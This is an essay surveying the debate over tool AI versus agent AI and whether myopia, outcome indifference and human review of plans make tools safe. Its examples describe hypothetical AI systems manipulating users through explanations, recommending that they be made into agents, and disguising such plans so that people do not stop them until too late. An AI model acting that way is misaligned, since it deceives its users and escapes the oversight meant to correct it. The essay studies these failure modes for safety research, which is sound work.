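# Whether the claimed safety properties of tool AI were illusory from the start

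## What tool AI was supposed to guarantee

Tool AI gives people answers, forecasts or plans and leaves any action to them. A route planner, the standard example, finds the quickest way across town and shows it on a map, and a person decides whether to drive that way. An agent instead chooses its outputs for their effects, and in practice it usually carries them out as well.

The term "tool AI" comes from a debate in the early 2010s about the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine at least as capable as people in every area. Advocates of tool AI thought that much of the danger came from building agents, and that people could get most of the benefits of AGI without them. They and later writers credited tools with three safety properties: a tool does not optimise for the long term, has no stake in what happens, and proposes plans without carrying them out. Sceptics reply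 that tools in real use never had these properties, or had them only in theory, because people build them into larger systems that remember, act and learn from results. If the sceptics are right, moving from tools to agents sacrifices little safety. The pressure to move is strong either way. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes several non-agentic designs as possibly safer, but still identifies economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight as a significant driver toward autonomy.

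### Karnofsky's proposal

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities. People kept asking GiveWell about the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a small charity whose staff argued that a superintelligent machine would probably wipe out humanity unless its builders first gave it the right values. In May 2011 Karnofsky talked about this with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the term "tool AI" to Karnofsky's discussion of that conversation, but notes that the idea is probably older.

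The idea took shape over eight days in the phone call and emails of Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). On 10 May Karnofsky asked why a computer that could calculate the consequences of different actions should not simply report them. On 13 May he wrote this down as a two-line program that computes a prediction from some data and a hypothetical action, then prints it. Two days later he reached for Google Maps. The user names a destination, the program returns directions and a picture of the journey, and the user can add constraints (a preferred road, say) and get a new answer. On 18 May he wrote out the whole program as pseudocode. In simplified notation it runs:

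```
1  score = make_scoring_rule(user's request)
2  for each action a in the list of possible actions:
3      outcome = predict(a, data)
4      value = score(outcome)
5      if value beats the best so far, remember a
6  report(the remembered action)
```

Line 1 turns what the user typed into a rule for scoring outcomes. For this step, Karnofsky assumed only a human-level understanding of what the user wants. Line 2 goes through a fixed list of actions, and line 3 predicts the outcome of each one from a fixed set of data too large for any person to process. Karnofsky thought only this prediction function had to exceed what people and computers could already do, and he pictured it as the human ability to predict, running on better hardware. Lines 4 and 5 score each predicted outcome and keep the best action. Line 6 displays that action, broken into its parts, with predictions for different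 times and assumptions.

In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, a public critique that drew a long reply from the institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky, Karnofsky (2012) defined tool AI and agent AI by what they do with the result of a search. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while the agent performs A. Replacing the reporting step with an execution step therefore turns the same program into an agent. Suppose three roads across town take 40, 48 and 55 minutes. Both systems compute the same times and choose the same road, but the tool draws the route on a map and the agent starts the car.

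A tool lets a person review the plan before anything happens, then reject it or change P and try again. Karnofsky also hoped that it would make the machine's reasoning transparent and provide a safe way to test a goal before anyone built it into an agent. But a fault in the search would affect both programs. When Karnofsky asked which function Tallinn was worried about, Tallinn named the prediction function, and he later compared it to a rug with all the potential problems swept under it.

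Karnofsky agreed with Tallinn that a tool AI would be "an enormously dangerous entity", because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He worried more about a person using it to seize power than about anything the program might do unprompted. His guarantee was only that a plan would not be carried out unless a person decided it should be. Even so, his critique allowed the program a few safe, pre-determined ways of collecting more data, and suggested that programmers could remove particular steps of human review once experience had shown that those steps worked. These exceptions are cautious, but they already start to turn the tool into an agent.

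He also assumed that a programmer could find line 6, the instruction to act. Planning software, he argued, considers and scores its options before it does anything, so a programmer can leave that last instruction out. His confidence in this fell over the next few years. Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had changed his view of AI risk, and he explained why at more length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He thought that with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, an effective agent might be much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Deep learning, which produces large networks that nobody wrote by hand, seemed to make the transparency he had counted on extremely hard to achieve. He still saw some potential in tools, but thought the approach was more likely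 to prove infeasible than he had before.

### Three properties and where they came from

**Separation of planning from action** means that the system proposes and someone else decides and executes, as when a driver uses a route planner. This is the property Karnofsky described. Researchers now tend to describe its absence. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), for instance, lists "directness of impact", the ability to affect the world with little or no human mediation, as one characteristic of agentic systems.

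**Myopia** means that training or design optimises the system only for its present output, with no credit for later effects. A myopic route planner is scored on today's journey, not on whether the driver opens the app tomorrow. The idea appeared, without the name, in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. One reader worried that an oracle (a question-answering system) might influence the questions people later asked it. Another replied that the oracle's entire utility function would concern the current question, so it would have no motive to influence the next one.

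Armstrong and O'Rourke's *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) turned this into a design requirement. Their "low-bandwidth Oracle" can only choose from a short list of answers that its designers believe to be safe. They called it crucial that the reward depend only on the next output, because a system rewarded across many questions could give a series of answers that are each harmless but together get it released.

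**Outcome indifference** means that the system does not choose its outputs for their effects on the world. The route planner forecasts 40 minutes on the motorway because the traffic data imply 40 minutes, whether or not the forecast sends more cars there. In *Superintelligence 16*, a discussion thread on Nick Bostrom's book, a commenter described Google Maps as "hugely 'indifferent'" between states of the world that leave the pixels on the user's screen unchanged. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls the opposite trait goal-directedness, which means preferring one environmental outcome to another, all else being equal.

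A forecaster can fail to be indifferent to the effects of its predictions even if nobody intended this. If it is rewarded for predictions that come true and has some freedom in how it phrases them, the answer that earns the most reward may be a self-fulfilling prediction. This is the wrong behaviour for many purposes. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions, which help them prevent what is predicted.

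Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a "counterfactual Oracle" to remove the incentive. On most occasions the system shuts down with zero reward, and only then do people read its answer. Occasionally an "erasure" occurs: nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic process waits to see what really happens and scores the answer against it. If F is the quantity in question and o the system's answer, the reward is

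R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E equals 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and S is a scoring rule whose expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. All the reward comes from cases in which nobody reads the answer. The best answer is therefore E(F | E), the value to expect if nobody ever reads it, and an answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing extra.

They tested the scheme on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a company would make 6 with the forecast hidden, publishing a forecast changes its profit to 70% of 6 plus 60% of the forecast. A published forecast of 6 therefore produces a profit of 7.8. The network learned to forecast 6, so its published forecast was wrong. A forecaster that earned its reward after publication would do better to announce 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. In this example, indifference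 makes the forecasts people read inaccurate.

A myopic AI is not necessarily indifferent to outcomes. The low-bandwidth Oracle is myopic because it gives one answer and gets one reward, but people see the answer before the reward arrives. If it predicts that a share will rise and investors rush to buy, it earns its reward by causing the rise. Armstrong and O'Rorke recognized this and advised people to ask such an Oracle only questions where publishing the answer would not change which answer was best.

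Separating planning from action does not guarantee either of the other two properties. Line 3 of the pseudocode is ambiguous, as a commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* noticed. The program might predict what happens if people carry out action a, or what happens if the program outputs a. In the second case, it searches its own possible messages for the one with the best effects, even though line 6 still only reports. Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, raised a related long-term worry. Any plan goes better with a superintelligent adviser on hand, so plans that bring people back to the program for more advice would tend to rank higher, even if the program had no preferences.

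Karnofsky's descriptions of tool AI show how the properties came to be conflated. In 2011 he called his Google Maps AGI "a form of Oracle". By 2012 he was insisting that the institute's oracle was different because it was an agent in a box, whereas a tool had no motivations and so no reason to trick anyone. That comes close to claiming outcome indifference, but he inferred it from the kind of program he had in mind and offered no mechanism to ensure it.

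Later writers attributed the oracle properties to language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of an existing text. Training scores each prediction against words that someone has already written, so the prediction's effect on a future reader doesn't affect the score. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* relates the argument of a pseudonymous writer, Janus, that GPT models are neither agents nor oracles nor "genies", systems that follow orders and then wait for more. In the newest version of the claim, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor with no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about.

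| Property | Who claimed it | Of what object |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of planning from action | Karnofsky | A complete software package, including its display |
| Myopia | Armstrong and O'Rourke, after commenters in 2012; later writers on text prediction | The reward of an oracle; the training of a language model |
| Outcome indifference | Armstrong and O'Rourke; Bengio and colleagues; more loosely, Karnofsky | The reward of an oracle; a trained predictor; a software package |

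The meaning of the label has kept changing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls current systems tools because they respond to individual prompts and keep no objectives across interactions, and one of its examples of a tool's work is carrying out the instruction "send this email". By Karnofsky's definition, a program that sends the email is an agent. The 2025 usage keeps something like myopia but drops the separation of planning from action.

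### Model, scaffold and workflow

The right-hand column of the table matters because an object can have a property that a larger system containing it lacks. The model is the trained network alone, which turns an input into an output. The scaffold is the ordinary code around the model, which feeds it prompts, keeps a memory, runs any outside programs the model calls and determines when to stop. The workflow consists of the people, software and institutions beyond the scaffold that use the outputs and send back new inputs.

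On 13 May 2011, before Karnofsky had finished his pseudocode, Tallinn described what would now be called a scaffold. He asked Karnofsky to imagine a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal. The program repeatedly queries the oracle for the packets of data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere, and sends them. However myopic and indifferent the oracle is, answering each query and retaining nothing, the combination is still a powerful agent with a lethal aim. Karnofsky accepted that such a loop would probably be easy to add but doubted that people would want to add one. He remarked that hooking a car up to Google Maps was neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person, a judgement that driverless taxis have since made outdated.

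Bengio and colleagues claim disinterest only for the Predictor, their name for the model, arguing that its training never rewards it for the effects of deploying its predictions. The scaffold may use predicted consequences, for example to withhold an answer that looks too likely to cause harm, and any agency the system needs goes there, in code that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues also say that their guarantees do not stop anyone from using the Predictor as part of an agentic system.

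Workflows are harder to inspect than scaffolds because nobody writes them down in one place. Suppose the route planner's model estimates journey times from road data and has no memory, and its scaffold only refreshes the map every minute. A million drivers follow the map, their cars change the traffic, and the model receives the changed traffic as new data. Each year the company keeps whichever version of the model brings the most drivers back to the app. No forecast takes next year into account, but this selection process rewards long-term effects. A human still drives every car, so planning remains separate from action, at least formally.

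Some later work assesses an AI system together with its surroundings. According to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), a system's degree of agency depends on its environment, goals, interface and supervision, and on design choices such as giving it tools. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, pictured general intelligence as a range of AI services rather than a single agent.

Whether the guarantees of tool AI were illusory therefore depends on which property and which level is meant. Myopia, outcome indifference and the separation of planning from action may each have been true of the model, the scaffold or the workflow in the tools that people built and used. If these properties held only in part, the remaining question is how much people lose by accepting agents instead.

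## The case that the guarantees never held

Later sceptics of tool AI still cite *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (Yudkowsky, 2012), a response to Karnofsky's critique. Yudkowsky argued that Karnofsky's pseudocode looked safe because short English phrases stood in for its hardest steps. He left open whether a program that only displays plans might be the best design.

### What the pseudocode left unexplained

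Yudkowsky counted four components of the "Google Maps AGI" that he called "magical", meaning that no one had yet described how they would work. The program needs them to understand what the user wants, predict what each action would lead to, find good plans without trying every possible one, and explain the result.

Karnofsky's program searches for a plan by going through a list of all possible actions, which no real planner can do. A route planner might use A*, a method that estimates the remaining distance and explores the most promising roads first. Faster variants guarantee only a route within a known factor of the best, and the details of the method determine which route comes out. Yudkowsky gave the Rubik's Cube as a harder case. Anyone can compute exactly what a sequence of turns does to a cube, yet it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15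 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. Someone can therefore know how to score a plan without knowing where to look for a good one. The resulting plan depends on the user's goal and also on which plans the search method can easily generate.

Explanation is the most important component for safety, because the user's review depends on it. If Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends a pawn move and someone asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a planner proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody could confirm unaided that the protein would fold as promised. If users demand plans they can understand, the program has to choose its words for their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky restated "explain the plan" as a procedure in which the program models the user and the universe, predicts how closely the user's beliefs will match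 the universe, and selects an explanation on that basis.

A little notation, which Yudkowsky did not use, makes the trouble visible. Let b(m) be what the user believes after reading message m, and w(m) how the world turns out once the user has read m and reacted. The program selects the m that maximises

match(b(m), w(m))

The program's message can influence the outcome it is scored against, so the program can score well either by informing the user or by getting the user to change the world to fit the message.

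Yudkowsky illustrated this with an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that the patient will unavoidably die soon and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing, and the forecast was accurate. The program took no action and told no lie, at least by its own scoring. Other scoring rules fail differently. If the program is scored only on reaching an outcome that it rates as good, it may give a false explanation that leads the user there. If it is scored on the user's happiness, it could raise its score by talking the user into taking drugs.

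This thought experiment uses a deliberately crude objective, and Yudkowsky said he was not claiming that any particular failure was certain. But it shows that a tool AI can stop being indifferent to outcomes when it reports its results, the step Karnofsky had treated as harmless.

Karnofsky answered in the comments that the reporting step does not have to optimise anything. His example was AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. He said a program could compute AIXI's best policy, print it using a fixed procedure that pursues no goal, and answer questions about its effects using another. The program would contain no code for carrying out the policy, and people would keep adjusting the program until the policy looked safe.

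Yudkowsky replied that AIXI's goals can refer only to its own sensory data, so nobody could tell it to want a change in the outside world. A fixed printing procedure would also have to decide which effects to mention. Suppose two plans would get his grandmother out of a burning house, but one would destroy her music collection. A program that does not know people value music may not mention the loss. If it lists every effect instead, the list will be too long for anyone to finish reading. Choosing the relevant effects requires knowledge of what the user wants, which is another of the four unexplained components.

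Karnofsky pointed to ordinary software such as Google Maps, which draws a route that a driver can check even though nobody could follow a dump of its calculations. Yudkowsky doubted that the comparison would extend to AGI. He cited the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest for predicting film ratings, which blended 107 algorithms and could not easily show why it recommended a film. Karnofsky suspected that its engineers had good interfaces for finding out, and the exchange ended without settling the question. Karnofsky's design does avoid the problem in the cure example if the fixed report is good enough to use, but neither man could point to software advanced enough to test whether it would be.

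### When the best plan is to build an agent

Even if a tool AI reported its plan with perfect honesty, the contents of the plan could still be a problem. Armstrong (2014) noted in *Tools want to become agents* that a good plan uses its owner's resources economically, and that the AI itself may be the most capable of those resources. For almost any goal, then, the best plan may be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", and the smarter the AI, the better this plan becomes. The plan might also do this less obviously, by copying the software into an agent as a side effect or by getting people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice, which Armstrong regarded as an indirect way of making it an agent.

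A tool AI could recommend building an agent as long as its candidate actions include building agents and it correctly predicts how effective they are. Armstrong also thought that a tool might conceal what its plan would do, and a reply in the comments explains how. Plan A reads "make me an agent, give me resources". Plan B is the same plan, described as "how to give everyone a hug and a pony". The program predicts that someone would stop plan A, but that nobody would object to plan B until it was too late. It therefore ranks plan B first because that plan is more likely to succeed, without intending to deceive anyone.

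Concealment, however, requires a program designed to score each plan together with its description and predict how people will react to both, which is the second reading of line 3 in Karnofsky's pseudocode. A program that scored each action as though people had simply carried it out would gain nothing by relabelling plan A. Armstrong shows what follows from the second, dangerous reading but gives no reason why a designer must adopt it.

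Armstrong's earlier essay, *Tools versus agents*, makes an argument that depends on the same condition. It imagines a plan to kill every human one at a time, starting with Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. An agent could start on this plan at once, but with a tool the plan would fail, because people would notice after one or two deaths and stop. A tool that ranks plans by their chance of success therefore never proposes this one. Requiring human approval removes such crude plans, but it also selects for seductive plans that people will not want to stop, at least until it is too late.

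One commenter on the 2014 essay thought a clear instruction would solve the problem, because a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would have no use for an agent that never stops. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" only makes the tool stop suggesting and doesn't limit what the plan contains. More than a decade later, *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* applied the argument to Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a non-agentic AI that explains and predicts. If someone asks this AI how cancer can be cured, it answers with a series of steps, one of which may be to build an agent that cures cancer.

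### Danger in the search itself

Armstrong argued that the tool is dangerous because it leads to an agent. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), the pseudonymous writer Veedrac went further, arguing that agents are only the usual means by which a deeper danger causes harm. The essay imagines a text-prediction model with every safety property an advocate could ask for. The model has no wants and no memory between runs, is limited to about ten seconds' worth of human thought per run, and has never learned anything about its own place in the world.

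A user asks a model for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short script that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each one, and runs the code. The model's training made it good at producing sensible replies, and a program that tries many ideas at once is a sensible reply to the question, so the model gives this answer without having any ambitions behind it.

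In the story, the user reads the script but does not run it. Veedrac then imagines what might happen if the user did. Copies of the script call more copies, some of them add error handling and a shared database, and the best-organised branch shuts down the rest. Each call to the model is as short-sighted as before, and the long-term pursuit of paperclips comes entirely from the code around it. Forbidding the model to call itself does not help, because it can recommend calling a different model. Even if people ask only for advice on running a paperclip factory, the model may help them invent self-replicating machines that anyone could later misuse.

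Veedrac concluded that the danger comes from a system being extremely good at general tasks, which brings dangerous things within reach of whoever asks. But Veedrac also conceded in the essay that "without the agent it is easier to abstain" from optimising the wrong things, a point that later arguments tend to omit. In the story, everyone stays safe because the user refuses to run the script.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation with the researcher John Wentworth, gives a more abstract version. The example is a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Wentworth expected most of the workable plans to involve acquiring power and resources, since these help with nearly everything. He also expected most ways of acquiring them to be bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan must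 meet many extra conditions to respect them. These problems arise before anyone has chosen a plan or acted on one. On this view, someone who asks for 100 plans should not expect 50 of them to be reasonable.

A commenter who had debated the subject with Yudkowsky replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument keeps the same form but fails for chess, where existing programs search for strong moves without endangering anyone. Its conclusion must therefore depend on some unspecified threshold of difficulty. Another commenter proposed that danger grows with difficulty and with how closely the task involves the outside world, so proving a famous conjecture might be safe and founding a billion-dollar company might not. That seems plausible, but it is a guess about future systems. It also implies that a tool's danger depends on what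 people ask it to do.

In *agency is not a natural kind*, Beard (2026) regards agency as a useful summary of how a system makes and acts on decisions, without a sharp boundary in nature. In the discussion below the essay, Beard agreed that very strong optimisers might doom humanity, and that their agency as such would not be the reason, but thought that nobody had to build them. If so, a modest tool can remain safe even though Veedrac is right about the source of the danger.

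### From classifying chess moves to playing them

The shortest objection does not depend on superintelligence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 paper that proposed Scientist AI, contrasts an agent trained to pursue a goal with a system trained to explain events and estimate their probabilities. Its examples include a chess program, which has a goal because it prefers winning to losing, and a classifier, which has no goal because it learns only to match observations.

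Raymond Douglas replied to the paper in 2025 that he could easily train a classifier of chess moves. Given a position, it might rate three moves as 70%, 20% and 10% likely to be the best. If someone relabels these outputs as moves and plays the top one each turn, the classifier has become a chess player, though nothing inside the network has changed. A few lines of code can do the relabelling, and so can a person who copies the top move onto a board.

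The example works because "best" in chess already means most likely to lead to a win. A network that sorted moves by whether they were legal would play badly if relabelled the same way. Relabelling turns a predictor into an effective agent when the predictor evaluates actions by their results, as Karnofsky's planner does, but it does much less to a system that forecasts rainfall. Douglas argued more broadly that any regular causal path from an oracle's answers to the world can act as a scaffold, even without feedback, and that people may find it harder to avoid building agents than to build them. He still called the proposal promising and thought its measures would push systems away from agency, but he objected that the paper drew the line too sharply and that the measures would probably fail at superhuman levels of ability.

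All these arguments assume that engineers can produce a tool-like model in the first place. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky's co-written 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, denies even this. It argues that engineers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them part by part, so they cannot get a docile tool just by wanting one. On this view, training for greater effectiveness tends to produce more driven systems, which is an empirical claim.

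### The argument in premises

The sceptics wrote at different times and for different purposes, and none of them set out the whole argument against the guarantees. It can be reconstructed as follows:

1. The risk from an AI system belongs to the closed loop of model, scaffold, workflow and world, and not to the model alone.
2. Every tool useful enough to matter sits in such a loop.
3. Inside the loop, myopia, outcome indifference and the separation of planning from action all fail.
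4. Therefore people who accept agents in place of tools give up little safety.

Premise 1 is largely conceptual. A model that nobody consults causes no harm, so it makes sense to assess the model together with how it is used. Veedrac and Wentworth would put more emphasis on the strength of the model's search. If strong search is the source of danger, a weak model in a tight loop may be fairly harmless, while a single answer from a very strong model may be dangerous without any loop.

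Premise 2 needs evidence about how people use tools. Yudkowsky offered everyday cases against Karnofsky's expectation that software would naturally make suggestions. Computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control without anyone's approval, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. He argued that getting human advice usually takes too much time or effort, or adds too little, which anticipates Gwern Branwen's economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. These cases show that much software acts by itself, but not that every tool does, unless "loop" covers any situation in which someone reads an answer and later asks another question. Defining it that broadly makes the premise true but not very informative.

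Premise 3 is three claims, and the arguments support them unevenly. Veedrac's story shows that a myopic model can power a system that isn't myopic. The cure example shows how a report can lose its indifference to outcomes. Armstrong's seductive plans and Douglas's relabelled classifier cast doubt on the separation of planning from action, since a person who approves every suggestion provides little separation. How well people check suggestions is a factual question. Each argument shows that a property can fail in some possible design, but we need observation to learn whether it failed in the tools people used, and how badly.

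A strong version of the scepticism tries to avoid this work by making premise 3 true by definition, so that any system is an agent if people act on its advice. A comment on Karnofsky's critique, *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, points in this direction. It asks how a tool ordered to reach a goal differs, as a machine, from an agent programmed with the same goal. The question is fair for a planner, since both run the same search. But a definition that covers all advice would also cover a printed road atlas. Drivers act on an atlas, yet it shows the same roads whichever way they intend to turn, and nobody selected its pages to bring about a particular journey. If the atlas is an agent, then being an agent is no longer a reason for worry, and "replacing tools with agents" no longer describes a change.

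The moderate version says that the three properties were weaker than advertised, and that the difference between tools and agents is one of degree. The arguments above support it much better, and it fits what Douglas wrote. But degrees are compatible with large differences, so the moderate version does not yield the conclusion without a further premise: **the tools people actually use must already be nearly as dangerous as the agents that would replace them.**

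Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tool with all three properties scores 1 on a scale of expected harm, the same tool in real use scores 4, and an agent doing the same work scores 10. The sceptics are right that the advertised score of 1 was wrong, but moving to the agent still adds 6. If the tool in real use scores 9, the move adds only 1. Premises 1 to 3 are true in both cases, so they don't establish how much expected harm the move adds.

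The sceptics said little about this gap. Armstrong came closest in 2012, when he in effect judged a superintelligent tool "slightly safer than a free agent", "but not by much". He gave no estimate, and his verdict concerned machines far more advanced than any that existed. Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought about what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion, but had not got far in stating it precisely. Neither man recommended agents. Yudkowsky wanted the builders of tools to employ the same safety specialists as the builders of agents, and someone who fully accepts his argument could just as well conclude that people should build neither.

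## The case that the guarantees were imperfect but real

Defenders of tool AI can accept that its safety properties sometimes failed, as long as tools in actual use are much less dangerous than the agents that would replace them.

### Answers that ignore the reader's response

In the online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a commenter claimed that Scientist AI is an agent as soon as anyone acts on its advice. Another commenter called this claim a sort of "no free lunch theorem" and argued that it was false.

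A powerful agent is worrying, the argument goes, because it selects its outputs to cause a certain outcome, even if people try to prevent it. It therefore has to give different outputs to people who will respond differently. An oracle selects its answer by a criterion such as truth, which does not depend on what anyone will do next. If people respond differently, the answer stays the same and the outcome changes.

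In symbols, which the commenter did not use, let r be the user's way of responding to messages, w(m, r) the state of the world after message m, V the value that the agent places on that state, and T the truth of the message. Then:

```
agent:   choose m to maximise V(w(m, r))
oracle:  choose m to maximise T(m)
```

Only the first line contains r. In the earlier example of three roads across town, now called A, B and C, the true times are 40, 48 and 55 minutes. The table compares an oracle that reports these times with a hypothetical agent built to send drivers down road B, past a shopping centre that pays for the traffic.

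| Driver's habit | Agent displays (A, B, C) | Driver takes | Oracle displays (A, B, C) | Driver takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the fastest road | 40, 38, 55 | B | 40, 48, 55 | A |
| Picks the second fastest, to avoid crowds | 40, 48, 55 | B | 40, 48, 55 | B |
| Picks the slowest, for the scenery | 40, 60, 55 | B | 40, 48, 55 | C |

All three drivers act on the oracle's display, but the oracle doesn't steer any of them towards a particular road. The agent gets every driver onto road B, and it shows the second driver the true times only because they happen to lead that driver there.

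This matters most when people take precautions. If a driver starts checking the display against a second app, an agent that can predict the check will look for a message that passes it. The oracle's errors don't adapt to the check, so a check that catches them now will probably keep catching them.

The commenter assumed that engineers had succeeded in building the oracle to specification, and set aside self-fulfilling prophecies, which are a real exception, in a footnote. Suppose depositors will empty a bank if a forecaster predicts its failure and leave their money there if it predicts survival. Either forecast would come true, so the truth depends on the forecast itself and can't settle which one to give. Something else about the program or its training decides whether the bank survives. Defenders of tools have to concede these cases. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes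 having the system predict a world where it does not exist or has no influence, which is close to Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual Oracle. With either approach, the forecast may be wrong once people read it.

Raymond Douglas, whose chess classifier opened the discussion, saw another gap. Several models of the world might fit all the data equally well, each giving its own consistent set of answers. A superintelligent system could pick whichever set it liked, and nobody could tell that it was choosing. The truth criterion neither rewards nor penalises the system for doing this.

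Requests for plans are an even harder case. One participant pointed out that people use answers in obvious ways, such as asking what code to put into a robot and then using it. The answer is correct only if the code does what they wanted, so an oracle trained only to give correct answers could still push the world in a particular direction. The defender of oracles agreed that plans draw more agency out of a system, but found them much less worrying than a scaffold that keeps feeding results back to the system.

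### Drexler's bounded services

Drexler had given a reason for that judgement in 2019. He distinguished advice that is good at producing results from advice that would produce good results if the client accepted it. Let p(a) be the chance that the client accepts advice a, and V(a) the value of carrying it out, with refusal worth nothing. The two kinds of adviser then maximise different quantities:

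```
results:               p(a) × V(a)
results if accepted:   V(a)
```

Suppose a candid plan is worth 10 and half of all clients would accept it, while an embellished plan is worth 7 and 90% would accept it. An adviser that multiplies each plan's value by its chance of acceptance scores the candid plan at 5 and the embellished one at 6.3, so it recommends the embellished plan. An adviser that scores only the plan's value gives them 10 and 7 and recommends the candid one. This second adviser gains nothing by manipulating the client, because its score ignores the chance of acceptance. Drexler also wanted advisers to offer several options with different costs, benefits and risks, and to let the client choose.

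This removes the incentive behind Armstrong's seductive plans, but it does not make the plans safe. The plan "Turn me into an agent" still ranks high if it would work, and Drexler acknowledged that avoiding such options depends on how good the options and their assessments are.

Drexler pictured advanced AI as a range of services, of which advice was only one. His standard example was translation. A translator takes in a text, produces a translation and stops. It might translate better if it knew more about psychology, history and chemistry than any person does, but developers who optimise it for quality and efficiency will direct all that knowledge at the text in hand. Drexler therefore argued that strong optimisation can limit a system as well as empower it, just as engineers who perfect a racing car end up with a vehicle that cannot carry a load of passengers. If a task is limited in space,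 time and scope, and developers penalise the system for resource use and side effects, distant consequences add nothing to its score and it has no incentive to pursue them.

That is an argument for myopia by design, and it depends on developers imposing those penalties. A company that sells one general model for every purpose has much less reason to remove abilities that a particular task does not need.

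Drexler also denied that a collection of services must add up to one big agent. Services can compete or criticise one another's proposals, and a client can consult one and then its rival, which would be impossible if they were a single system with a single goal. He also expected people to keep control of strategy. The need for speed favours handing missile guidance and financial trading to AI, but a system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options. A leader in a hurry can still choose one of them.

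He conceded that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that services that can do anything can also build agents. Because so many people want AGI, he thought someone would probably build it unless others actively prevented it. Services that interact might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and people might deliberately build systems to make money without limit, a problem he considered particularly difficult. Competition could undermine even his honest adviser, because the most popular systems may be the ones that tell clients what they like to hear. He therefore argued that people could get most of what they want from AI without agents, but did not predict that they would stop there.

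### How the method of training changes the odds

An oracle with the right criterion and a service with the right limits are both designs, and training may not deliver what the designer had in mind. A commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, who declined to defend the paper's own arguments, offered a way to think about the odds. Training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent when:

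- the reward depends more on outcomes;
- those outcomes come later;
- the system and the world respond to each other more quickly;
- more of the world lies between the model and the outcomes that count.

At one extreme, developers might train a system on a company's share price over a period of years, with many actions and observations every second. If the resulting system is competent at all, it is almost certain to be a powerful agent, because training has selected it for steering the world toward certain states. Reinforcement learning on the language models of the time was far less extreme, since it rewarded outcomes over shorter periods and with looser ties to the outside world. At the other extreme, as when a model predicts the next word of an existing text, the training score depends directly on the output and there is hardly any feedback from one moment to later ones, so nothing selects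 the model for being good at causing outcomes.

The commenter acknowledged that someone could copy a powerful agent by training a model on its outputs, without rewarding an outcome. A little scaffolding might also turn a predictor into an agent, and an agent might even emerge by accident, since nobody understands these systems well enough to rule it out. But these possibilities do not make the odds equal everywhere on the spectrum, and being able to choose not to build the scaffold is an important difference.

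Douglas accepted the spectrum but was less confident about how much protection it offers. He argued that a system that predicts agents over long periods will learn how agents reach their goals, and that one that predicts deceivers might come to see itself as a deceiver. A sufficiently good general predictor would also know how to get around most of the proposed safeguards. Most of this concerns what a model knows how to do, while the spectrum concerns what training selects it to do. A model can still act on what it knows, though, and neither side had an experiment showing how often that happens.

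Another participant raised a more awkward objection, asking what happens if an outside force, such as competition, requires a fixed level of ability. Because agency is useful, a system trained without rewards for outcomes may need more computing power to become equally good at, say, curing cancer, and more computing power may bring more agency with it. In an extreme case, developers could stop training altogether and try random settings of a network until one happened to perform well. That would reward no behaviour, yet the participant doubted that anyone would think it safer.

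Suppose, using invented numbers, that training on outcomes produces 8 points of agency per unit of computing power and training on outputs produces 2. If training on outcomes needs one unit to reach the required ability and training on outputs needs three, the totals are 8 and 6, so training on outputs is still safer. If training on outputs needs five units, its total is 10 and training on outcomes is safer. The participant did not know which case was realistic, and suspected that the answer depended on the ability and might take experiments to settle.

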